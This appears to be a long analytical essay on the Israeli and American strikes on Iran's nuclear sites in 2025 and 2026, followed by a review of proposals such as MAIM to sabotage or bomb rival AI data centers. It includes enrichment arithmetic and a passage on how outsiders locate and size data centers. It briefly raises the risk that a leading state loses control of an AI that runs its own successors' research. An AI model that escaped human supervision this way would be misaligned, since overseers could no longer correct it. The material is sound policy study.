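Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. It called the strikes "pre-emptive" and said that Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to a parliamentary briefing reposted as Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that in recent months Iran had taken unprecedented steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons, and that it might have a bomb within a year or even a few months. Even on that timetable, no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent, so the strikes were preventive, like those of 1981 and 2007.

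There was good evidence that Iran had highly enriched uranium. In May the IAEA had reported that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had grown by about half in three months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*. The agency later estimated that the stock was 440.9 kilograms on the day Israel attacked. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, it has two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, so most of the work of reaching weapons grade has been done. Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which was enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, if Iran enriched the material further.

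Zimmt estimates that Iran could have enriched this stock to 90 percent in less than two weeks and was probably a few months from a first, basic nuclear capability. In February 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, boasted on television that Iran had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security" (Levite and Dalton 2026).

American intelligence did not share Netanyahu's view that Iran was moving toward a weapon. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran was not building one and that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. Earlier American assessments, summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), had also found that Iran had not mastered all the necessary technologies. In June, when reporters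 reminded President Donald Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said and thought Iran was very close to a bomb. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce one within weeks to months if it decided to. This was a statement about Iran's abilities, so it did not contradict her testimony that Iran was not building a weapon.

In 2007 President Bush refused to bomb al-Kibar when his agencies could not find the rest of a weapons program. In 2025 President Trump joined an attack on Iran although his agencies had not found that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iran had far more of the necessary material and knowledge than Syria had in 2007, so the agencies had to infer less about what it could do, but its intentions were no clearer than Syria's had been.

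Zimmt thinks Khamenei held back from ordering a bomb because he feared a war with Israel and, worse, with the United States. If so, the threat of attack was restraining Iran when Israel attacked. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* describes the problem from Iran's side, where the ability to build a bomb quickly may make enemies cautious but can also provoke them to attack before the bomb exists.

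Israel faced no technical deadline as clear as a reactor's start-up date. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, which planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that day, so the inspection never took place (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June. Iran was unusually exposed because the network of allied armed groups it had relied on to deter Israel had collapsed. That weakness might not have lasted, which gave Israel a reason to act soon even if Iran was not weeks away from a bomb.

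### What the bombs hit

Israel struck nuclear facilities, nuclear scientists and senior commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, but did not attack Fordow. The United States attacked on 21 June in an operation called Midnight Hammer. According to the Congressional Research Service, it involved more than 125 American aircraft, including seven B-2 bombers, and about 75 precision-guided weapons. The bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s on Fordow and Natanz. The United States also fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* suggests that the aim was perhaps to collapse the tunnel entrances there.

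Israel had attacked Osirak and al-Kibar without warning and destroyed each in one raid. At Fordow, Iran had eight days between the first Israeli strikes and the American ones. It had produced most of its 60 percent uranium there, and before the war it had told the IAEA that it would take "special measures" to move nuclear material if anyone attacked. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* finds it unclear whether Iran moved any during those eight days. The 60 percent uranium was in a gas compound weighing about 650 kilograms, so a truck or two could have carried it, even with its containers.

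Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued that it hardly mattered where the uranium was, because Iran would have to convert the gas to metal before it could make a bomb, and the strikes had destroyed the conversion plant at Isfahan. That is a real obstacle, but a workshop that converts enough uranium for a few bombs could be much smaller than the plants that made the stock. Zimmt thinks Iran may still be able to convert uranium to metal.

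### Rival estimates of the delay

The White House declared that the nuclear sites had been "obliterated". Within days, a preliminary report leaked in which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the delay at only a few months. Officials dismissed that estimate as a low-confidence judgment, and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July, the Pentagon's spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put it at many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

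These estimates cover different tasks. Restarting a few rows of centrifuges is a much smaller job than rebuilding Fordow, and neither is the same as making a bomb. The estimates also depend heavily on whether Iran can still get at its uranium enriched to 60 percent.

Starting with 60 percent uranium greatly reduces the enrichment needed for a bomb. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By a rough calculation using the standard formula, it takes about 86 units to turn 60 percent uranium into enough 90 percent uranium for one bomb, if the leftover uranium is 5 percent uranium-235. Starting from natural uranium takes about 5,400. Zimmt estimates that at least several hundred of Iran's advanced centrifuges survived. If Iran has 300 and each does 5 units a year, together they do 1,500 units a year.

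| Starting material | Work for one bomb | Time with 300 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent uranium | 86 units | About three weeks |
| Natural uranium | 5,400 units | More than three and a half years |

These times exclude setting up the machines, converting the uranium to metal and building the weapon, which would add months or more. But they help explain how people could agree about the damage to the plants and still disagree by years about the delay. The longer estimates are reasonable if the bombs buried the uranium beyond recovery. If Iran can recover even a tenth of it, the loss of three large plants matters much less, because 300 centrifuges would fit in a small building.

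### From June 2025 to Operation Epic Fury

After the June strikes, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran later let inspectors back into the facilities the war had not affected, but not into those Israel and the United States had bombed. On 2 February 2026, Iran wrote to the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*.

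Iran fixed several missile sites quickly but made slower progress on its nuclear sites. Zimmt writes that Iran tried to restore some enrichment capability at Fordow and sped up construction at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site a little over a mile from Natanz. The Arms Control Association found no evidence that Iran was trying to dig up its uranium enriched to 60 percent, most of which was probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. It concluded that if Iran had decided early in 2026 to build a bomb, it would have needed longer to do so than before.

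The nuclear danger had therefore probably receded when Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. The Americans called their campaign Epic Fury and the Israelis called theirs Roaring Lion. The two governments again described the attack as "pre-emptive", according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). This time their aims went well beyond nuclear sites, and the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) lists regime change as well as the nuclear and missile programs. Begin had never claimed that Israel needed to remove Saddam Hussein to deal with Osirak. The 2026 strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

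On 4 March, after the early strikes, the IAEA reported that satellite images showed no damage to facilities containing nuclear material, though they showed some "at entrances", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs*. Israel put more effort into sites it linked to weapon design. In March it hit an underground compound called Min-Zadai, and it has twice struck Taleghan 2, a site associated with testing high explosives.

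In May the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the attacks had crippled Iran's work on nuclear weapons. It saw no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or begun rebuilding the bombed enrichment facilities. But the attackers had not directly targeted the tunnels near Isfahan and Natanz where the Institute thinks most of the enriched uranium is stored, according to The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*.

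Iran and the United States agreed to a Pakistani-mediated ceasefire on 8 April. Pakistan announced a peace agreement on 14 June, and the two sides then signed a 14-point memorandum. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. Two weeks after the announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. The negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, but fighting resumed on 8 July. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* found that there were no talks on ending the conflict by late August.

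In early November, Open Magazine's *Trump threatens Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reported that talks in Doha were under way again and mentioned reports of new American strikes on Qeshm Island. On 13 November, International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that Trump saw no need for a nuclear deal and that Iranian officials refused to send their enriched uranium abroad. On 26 November, after what Cook calls months of relative quiet, Trump said any new attack would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain".

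Unlike Syria in 2007, Iran retaliated. It fired ballistic missiles at Israel in 2025. In 2026 it took control of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and attacked targets in neighboring countries, including data centers in the Gulf. In *Strategic Attack on Iran*, Schmitt (2026) concluded from Epic Fury that airpower is "both essential and insufficient".

### What nobody can now check

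By late November 2026 no inspector had entered any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025. Grossi told the IAEA's board that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason inspectors could not return.

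News stories still cite the figure of 440.9 kilograms, but that was Iran's uranium stock on 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the IAEA cannot establish how much Iran has now, in what form, or where. The agency knows even less about the plant it had planned to inspect on 13 June. In November 2025 it reported that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, and Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the June strikes had affected it.

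In June CNN reported that Iran had collapsed some of the tunnels and mined the entrances, according to the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il (2026). The site pointed out that Iran could later say that some of the material was impossible to recover. Mines would slow down a commando raid, but also inspectors and the Iranians themselves.

The facility at Pickaxe Mountain is up to 100 meters underground, beneath granite, and analysts doubt that even the GBU-57 could destroy it. Since mid-2025 Iran has fenced the site and reinforced several tunnel entrances. Iran says no nuclear activity takes place there, and Trump said in late November that the United States had seen no "real activity" recently. A week later the Israeli commentator Amir Bar-Shalom of Zman Israel wrote that centrifuges there were ready to run. Both statements could be true, because a plant can be ready without operating, but the IAEA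 cannot check either one while Iran keeps its inspectors out.

In November analysts also noticed a new site near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. The Institute for Science and International Security said that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out". Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, thinks it is probably a missile base, because the mountain's shape and the early construction suit one, but he wants to see the permanent surface buildings before he is more confident. The work began around the turn of the year and continued through the war. Daily satellite pictures show the color of the rock that workers dig out, but not what Iran intends to put inside. Israel resolved a similar doubt about al-Kibar with photographs of the interior from one official's computer, but Iran now has several sites whose purpose is unclear.

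Repairs to the weapons-related sites are easier to see. In July, Ynet cited satellite images published by CNN in reporting that Iran was restoring Taleghan 2. In October, Ynet reported that Iran was clearing debris and fixing damage at Min-Zadai.

### Did force buy years?

The case that it did begins with the three enrichment plants operating in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of them, and no Iranian bomb has appeared in the year and a half since. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear specialist, told Israel National News (*The threat from Isfahan*, 2026) that the attacks had delayed the program significantly, although he still considered Isfahan a major threat. Israel also killed scientists whose experience Iran cannot quickly replace. The attacks revealed how thoroughly Israeli and Western intelligence had penetrated the program, so Iranian leaders have to assume that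 their enemies would discover a secret attempt to build a bomb and attack that too.

The absence of a bomb is weak evidence of a long delay. American intelligence did not think Iran was building one before the attack, so Iran might have had none by now even without the attack. The repeated attacks also give little reason to think that the first one set the program back by the many years that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had spoken of. Israel and the United States attacked again after eight months, and before the end of 2026 Trump was threatening to strike a site that neither country had put out of action. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs after further processing.

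The loss of inspections is a more certain harm. Iran had already restricted them in 2021, which is one reason nobody knows how many centrifuges it has, but until June 2025 the agency could still measure the most dangerous material to a tenth of a kilogram. Now governments must rely on satellites and spies. Israel would have a better chance of noticing a large new plant in Iran than it had in Iraq after 1981, because Iran is under constant watch, while few outsiders were looking for the program Iraq concealed. Noticing a few hundred centrifuges in an existing tunnel would be much harder. If Israel's intelligence is as good as its raids suggest, the strikes may have delayed Iran's program by a year or two at an acceptable risk. Without confidence in that intelligence, it is hard to say that Iran's uranium is less of a danger now that inspectors can't measure it.

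### The argument in Tehran

For decades Iran's policy was to be able to build a bomb without building one. Khamenei called nuclear weapons religiously forbidden but thought the ability to make them would deter attack. The strikes discredited that policy among some of its supporters. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei who had been defense minister in the late 1990s, said he would support developing a bomb if he could return to that time. In September, 71 members of parliament had called for nuclear weapons. One of them, Ahmad Naderi, proposed leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, keeping Iran's capabilities ambiguous and eventually testing a weapon.

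After the second war, calls for Iran to build a bomb grew stronger. The legislator Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of building a bomb and should therefore finish one. Mostafa Najafi, a commentator close to the Revolutionary Guards, said that staying just short of a bomb might invite attack, as it had for Iran.

As with Saddam Hussein, some of this ambition predated the strikes. Dozens of legislators had asked for a change of nuclear policy in October 2024, after Iran's exchanges of fire with Israel and the assassination in Tehran of Hamas's leader. The strikes gave them a better argument and more allies.

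Other Iranians drew the opposite lesson. In November 2025 Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, argued in an article that Iran had "absolutely no need" for a bomb, listing ten cases in which enemies had attacked nuclear-armed states. Zimmt finds some of these cases weak, since several involved forces abroad and none threatened a regime's survival. The commentator Davud Heshmati argued more convincingly that a test would reveal the program and that a few bombs would not deter anyone who could destroy them first, so Iran would also need weapons able to survive an attack. Ariabarzan Mohammadi of the University of Tehran thought that deterrence required at least thirty bombs and tests of ten.

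The second war also gave opponents of a bomb an alternative. Rezaei, who had asked for nuclear weapons in 1988, now said that the Strait of Hormuz was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". Closing the strait damages the whole world economy, and Iran can do it without enriching any uranium.

These statements are imperfect evidence of what the leadership will do. Some officials may speak against a bomb to hide work on one, and some legislators who demand one have no say in the decision. Zimmt concludes the debate is unresolved. In September 2025, before the second war, Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at a United Nations disarmament institute, thought Iran was unlikely to change course because its military leaders knew they could not protect a small arsenal or count on allies for help.

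The death of Khamenei may matter more than any of these arguments. In October 2024 another adviser, Kamal Kharrazi, said that Iran had the technical ability to make a bomb and that only the supreme leader's position prevented it. Israel and the United States have since killed Khamenei, and his son is not necessarily committed to the same restraint. Zimmt recommends convincing the new leadership that building a bomb would endanger the regime's survival. That threat works only if Iran's leaders believe they will be safer without a bomb, and it is weaker now because the two governments attacked in February 2026, with the declared aim of regime change, when Iran had no bomb.

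## Proposals to strike or sabotage AI data centers

People who want governments to be ready to attack data centers have different reasons. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue data center by airstrike" to enforce it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that rival powers will threaten each other's AI projects anyway, and that governments could use those threats to keep the peace. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wanted Washington to plan how to stop China from developing AGI, possibly by bombing.

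### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state racing toward superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the technology. With control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and without it, the AI threatens every country. Rivals that expect either outcome would rather sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. They named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and thought it was already taking shape.

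The argument also requires sabotage to be feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A country a few months behind in AI can normally hope to catch up. They think a recursion might make a lead of a few months overwhelming, and that the leader could also lose control of its AI because humans would supervise so little of the process.

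Sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to start with milder actions and escalate only if the rival continues. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the list to killing leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the most severe methods. Israel probably escalated in a similar way against Iraq, from diplomatic complaints to sabotage and assassination, but none of it persuaded Iraq to give up Osirak.

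### From prediction to recommendation

MAIM combines a forecast that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance with a policy of keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, so that no state can win the race before others stop it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticizes the original paper for blurring the two. A defender of MAIM, replying under the article, conceded that this "could have been clearer in the paper."

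The policy would have governments put data centers far from cities, let rivals see some of what goes on inside, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American "AI Manhattan Project" because they expect rivals to find and sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

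The defender also suggested that a state could threaten to attack any project that tried to build a large underground data center. The start of construction would trigger the attack, perhaps years before anyone trained a dangerous model there. Ehud Barak's 2012 warning about Iran's "zone of immunity" followed the same logic, since he worried about when the target would become too well protected to attack.

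Someone could accept the forecast that China is likely to attack American data centers and still reject the policy, because the United States could respond by defending the data centers better.

### Stokes on Chinese data centers

Stokes helps run research on Indo-Pacific security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists. He asks what the United States and China would do while both pursue it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but Stokes explicitly declines to judge whether it will arrive.

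The United States leads by some months, but Stokes thinks China might overtake it with a surprise breakthrough. He wants Washington to consider whether it could respond with diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. These could be preventive strikes, made before China had AGI. He says conventional munitions can destroy a data center, and he thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French-language article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

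His formal recommendation, which is milder than the headlines, is an exercise in which officials would work out at what point and how they might stop a Chinese AGI project. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. That seems sensible whether or not one supports bombing, because in 2007 Bush and Olmert did not discover that their standards of evidence differed until al-Kibar was within months of completion.

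Stokes also gives reasons to doubt that a strike would be worth it. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. A government that bombed China to prevent AGI would risk war to stop an advantage that might never appear. He adds that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, in which case officials would not know when the moment they had rehearsed for had come.

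He also wants the United States to be ready to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, although he concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to steal technology.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centers over how China might use them later would be "the height of recklessness". China.com (2026), a Chinese news portal, used a similar phrase in its headline. Hartung's objection applies to any preventive strike, including the one on Osirak, but it is stronger for a strike on China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

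In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already fighting the United States, so those attacks are weak evidence of what would follow a surprise strike in peacetime.

### Which nuclear precedents the authors use

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They also compare controls on AI chips with controls on bomb material. Hendrycks and Khoja later described the parallel with MAD as a teaching device and wrote that MAIM is a form of preemption, "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts."

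They published this in September 2025, three months after American bombers hit Fordow. It appeals directly to attacks on nuclear facilities as a model, but they do not mention Osirak or al-Kibar, and neither does Stokes in his summary. At the September event he compared AI with nuclear weapons only to argue that officials should learn the science first and then derive policy from it. Wildeford and Delaney test MAIM against Cold War deterrence. The comparison with the two Israeli raids therefore comes largely from readers, who see similarities between data centers and reactors and between MAIM and the Begin Doctrine.

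The Begin Doctrine is a fair comparison for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and in one respect a better one than mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD a government retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first to stop a rival from gaining sole possession of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption because they regard such possession as an imminent threat to a state's existence. By the usual definitions, attacking an unfinished AI project would be preventive, not preemptive, unless its owner was about to use it against someone. Begin reasoned much as Hendrycks and Khoja do, treating an Iraqi bomb as intolerable whether or not Iraq had decided to drop it.

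### The chain of claims behind the forecast

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the forecast into claims that each depend on the one before. He assumes the United States leads and China is the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it attacks and delays American AI development by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

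| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Delaney gives only the last figure, but the 17 percent matters just as much to anyone deciding whether to encourage MAIM, because it covers the cases most likely to end in a major war. He also describes the 25 percent as the chance of a delay of at least six months, but by his own definitions that chance is 42 percent, the sum of the last two rows. The chain also omits the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, an American slowdown caused by the threat alone. These figures are one person's guesses, so small differences between them mean little.

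The first claim depends partly on whether Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence, because a government that does not will not risk a war to prevent it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Stokes similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

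The case for a strike also depends on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if other countries can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Submarines are hard to find, and nobody can directly hack a warhead that is not on a network. If AGI threatened these arsenals, governments could automate retaliation or authorize more people to launch. Both steps would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war, but they would give China an alternative to attacking data centers. Goldstein and Salib concede that a country with AGI might still win proxy wars and push its rivals out of whole regions.

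Wildeford and Delaney add that the gap between the two countries may stay small, or that China could close it by stealing the model weights. The defender of MAIM replied that theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage. Counting theft as sabotage stretches the idea a long way, since MAIM could then come true without anyone damaging an AI project.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

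In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised what seems to me the hardest problem for MAIM as deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an argument that a state loses its AI project whether it stops the project itself or suffers sabotage, so it may as well race and hope the sabotage fails.

In a simple model, winning the race is worth V to a government, sabotage succeeds with probability p, and successful sabotage does the government additional harm C beyond the loss of the project. If stopping is worth nothing, the government should race whenever (1 − p)V exceeds pC. If C is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, C has to exceed a quarter of V for the threat to deter the government. A government that fears its rival will go ahead without it has even less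 reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to race. The threat would push it toward safer research methods and make it spend money on defenses. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would also learn how hostile its intentions were. Slowing a rival down and learning about it are real benefits, but they amount to less than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja also maintain that, in practice, no state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

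Begin's 1981 declaration was a public threat of the kind MAIM requires, and Israel had just shown that it would carry out such a threat. Syria still began secretly building al-Kibar about twenty years later.

### Where to draw the line

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could keep taking small steps toward superintelligence, none of them large enough to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the related criticism that MAIM in its current form falls short of what deterrence generally needs, a clear red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it.

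Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the line. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too short for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if necessary. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

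But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They write that a threat to attack at that point would not effectively shape what rivals expect. Stokes's proposed exercise is about stopping China from reaching AGI, so the participants would first have to decide what counts as AGI. He separately recommends tracking performance thresholds for advanced AI systems, which might help.

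### Attacks can be deterred too

The risk of retaliation could deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotage was riskier than American superintelligence. Stokes is more optimistic about cyberattacks, but the response would depend on how the target interpreted the attack, and the target might not know whether missiles would follow.

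Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates this danger. They argue that governments will be tempted to attack with or without MAIM, so it is better to agree on gradual steps and keep talking. This is persuasive if an attack is already likely, but if most governments have never seriously considered bombing a data center, preparing plans and announcing threats could make an attack more likely.

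They also argue that the fear of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can prove who would be responsible. But they want early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival could easily misread an anonymous attack. Olmert reportedly dealt with this problem in 2007 by keeping quiet in public while sending word to Assad through Turkey's prime minister. Two nuclear powers might do something similar, provided the attacker was willing to admit privately what it had done.

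### Choosing between defense and vulnerability

To judge whether governments should want MAIM, rather than whether it will happen, Delaney compares a nuclear war that starts with sabotage, a joint slowdown by the United States and China, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. How these outcomes rank depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how much better or worse sharing the future with China would be. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept a serious risk of war to get one.

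A supporter of MAIM would put data centers in remote places and leave them somewhat exposed to foreign spies, while an opponent would fortify them, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney think the opponent's approach is risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

Other writers reject the choice. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become better able to withstand whatever rivals do with advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Delaney thinks that supporters and opponents of MAIM should both fund verification research, since either side may one day want an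 agreement to limit AI development and would need a way to check compliance.

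## Timing, certainty and secrecy: comparing reactors with data centers

A government that acted on any of these proposals would have to judge, as Begin had to in 1981 and Olmert in 2007, how sure it was of the target's purpose, how long it could wait, and whether it could keep the attack quiet.

| | Osirak (1981) | al-Kibar (2007) | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders know about the site? | Yes, Iraq had declared it | Only as a suspicious building until March 2007 | Usually, from permits, company statements and satellite pictures |
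| What could they estimate? | Plutonium per year | Plutonium per year | Power supply and number of chips |
| What could they not establish? | Whether Iraq could cheat unnoticed | Where the rest of a weapons program was | What the owner is training and how capable it will be |
| Deadline for a strike | Start-up, expected in July or September 1981 | Start-up, expected in late 2007 | No single event |
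| Time taken to act | Eight months from the cabinet's decision | Six months from proof | No peacetime case |
| Could the owner deny the loss? | Perhaps, until Israel announced the raid | Yes, and Syria did | No, but it might deny the cause |
| Other uses | Research | None that analysts could find | Computing for businesses, governments and the public |

### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centers are easier to find than al-Kibar was. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes a survey of the biggest ones. The survey started with 13 American sites in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and now covers 99 around the world. The computing equipment at the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 megawatts. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, about 18 times as much as Osirak would have produced at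 its design power.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, data centers look like warehouses or factories except for the cooling units on the roof or along the walls, the rows of diesel generators for backup power, and the electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings like those Amazon had built in Indiana.

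The researchers can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed almost exactly the same figure. But when they mistook the equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They now expect four out of five of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

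To get from power to chips, the researchers need to know what the owner has been buying. They estimate each company's chip purchases and assume that new chips go into service about three months later. Those purchases are themselves uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the group relied on financial reports and analysts' estimates to count the world's AI chips. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity.)

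The same methods work in China, though public records are less helpful there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about an eighteenth of Colossus 2. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

The group estimates that its survey covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. The survey may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious fans outside for analysts to spot. Intelligence agencies presumably miss less, since they have better satellites and can also use spies and intercepted messages. In 2005, American analysts could only label the building at al-Kibar "enigmatic", but they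 would usually identify a big AI data center quickly.

### What they cannot see

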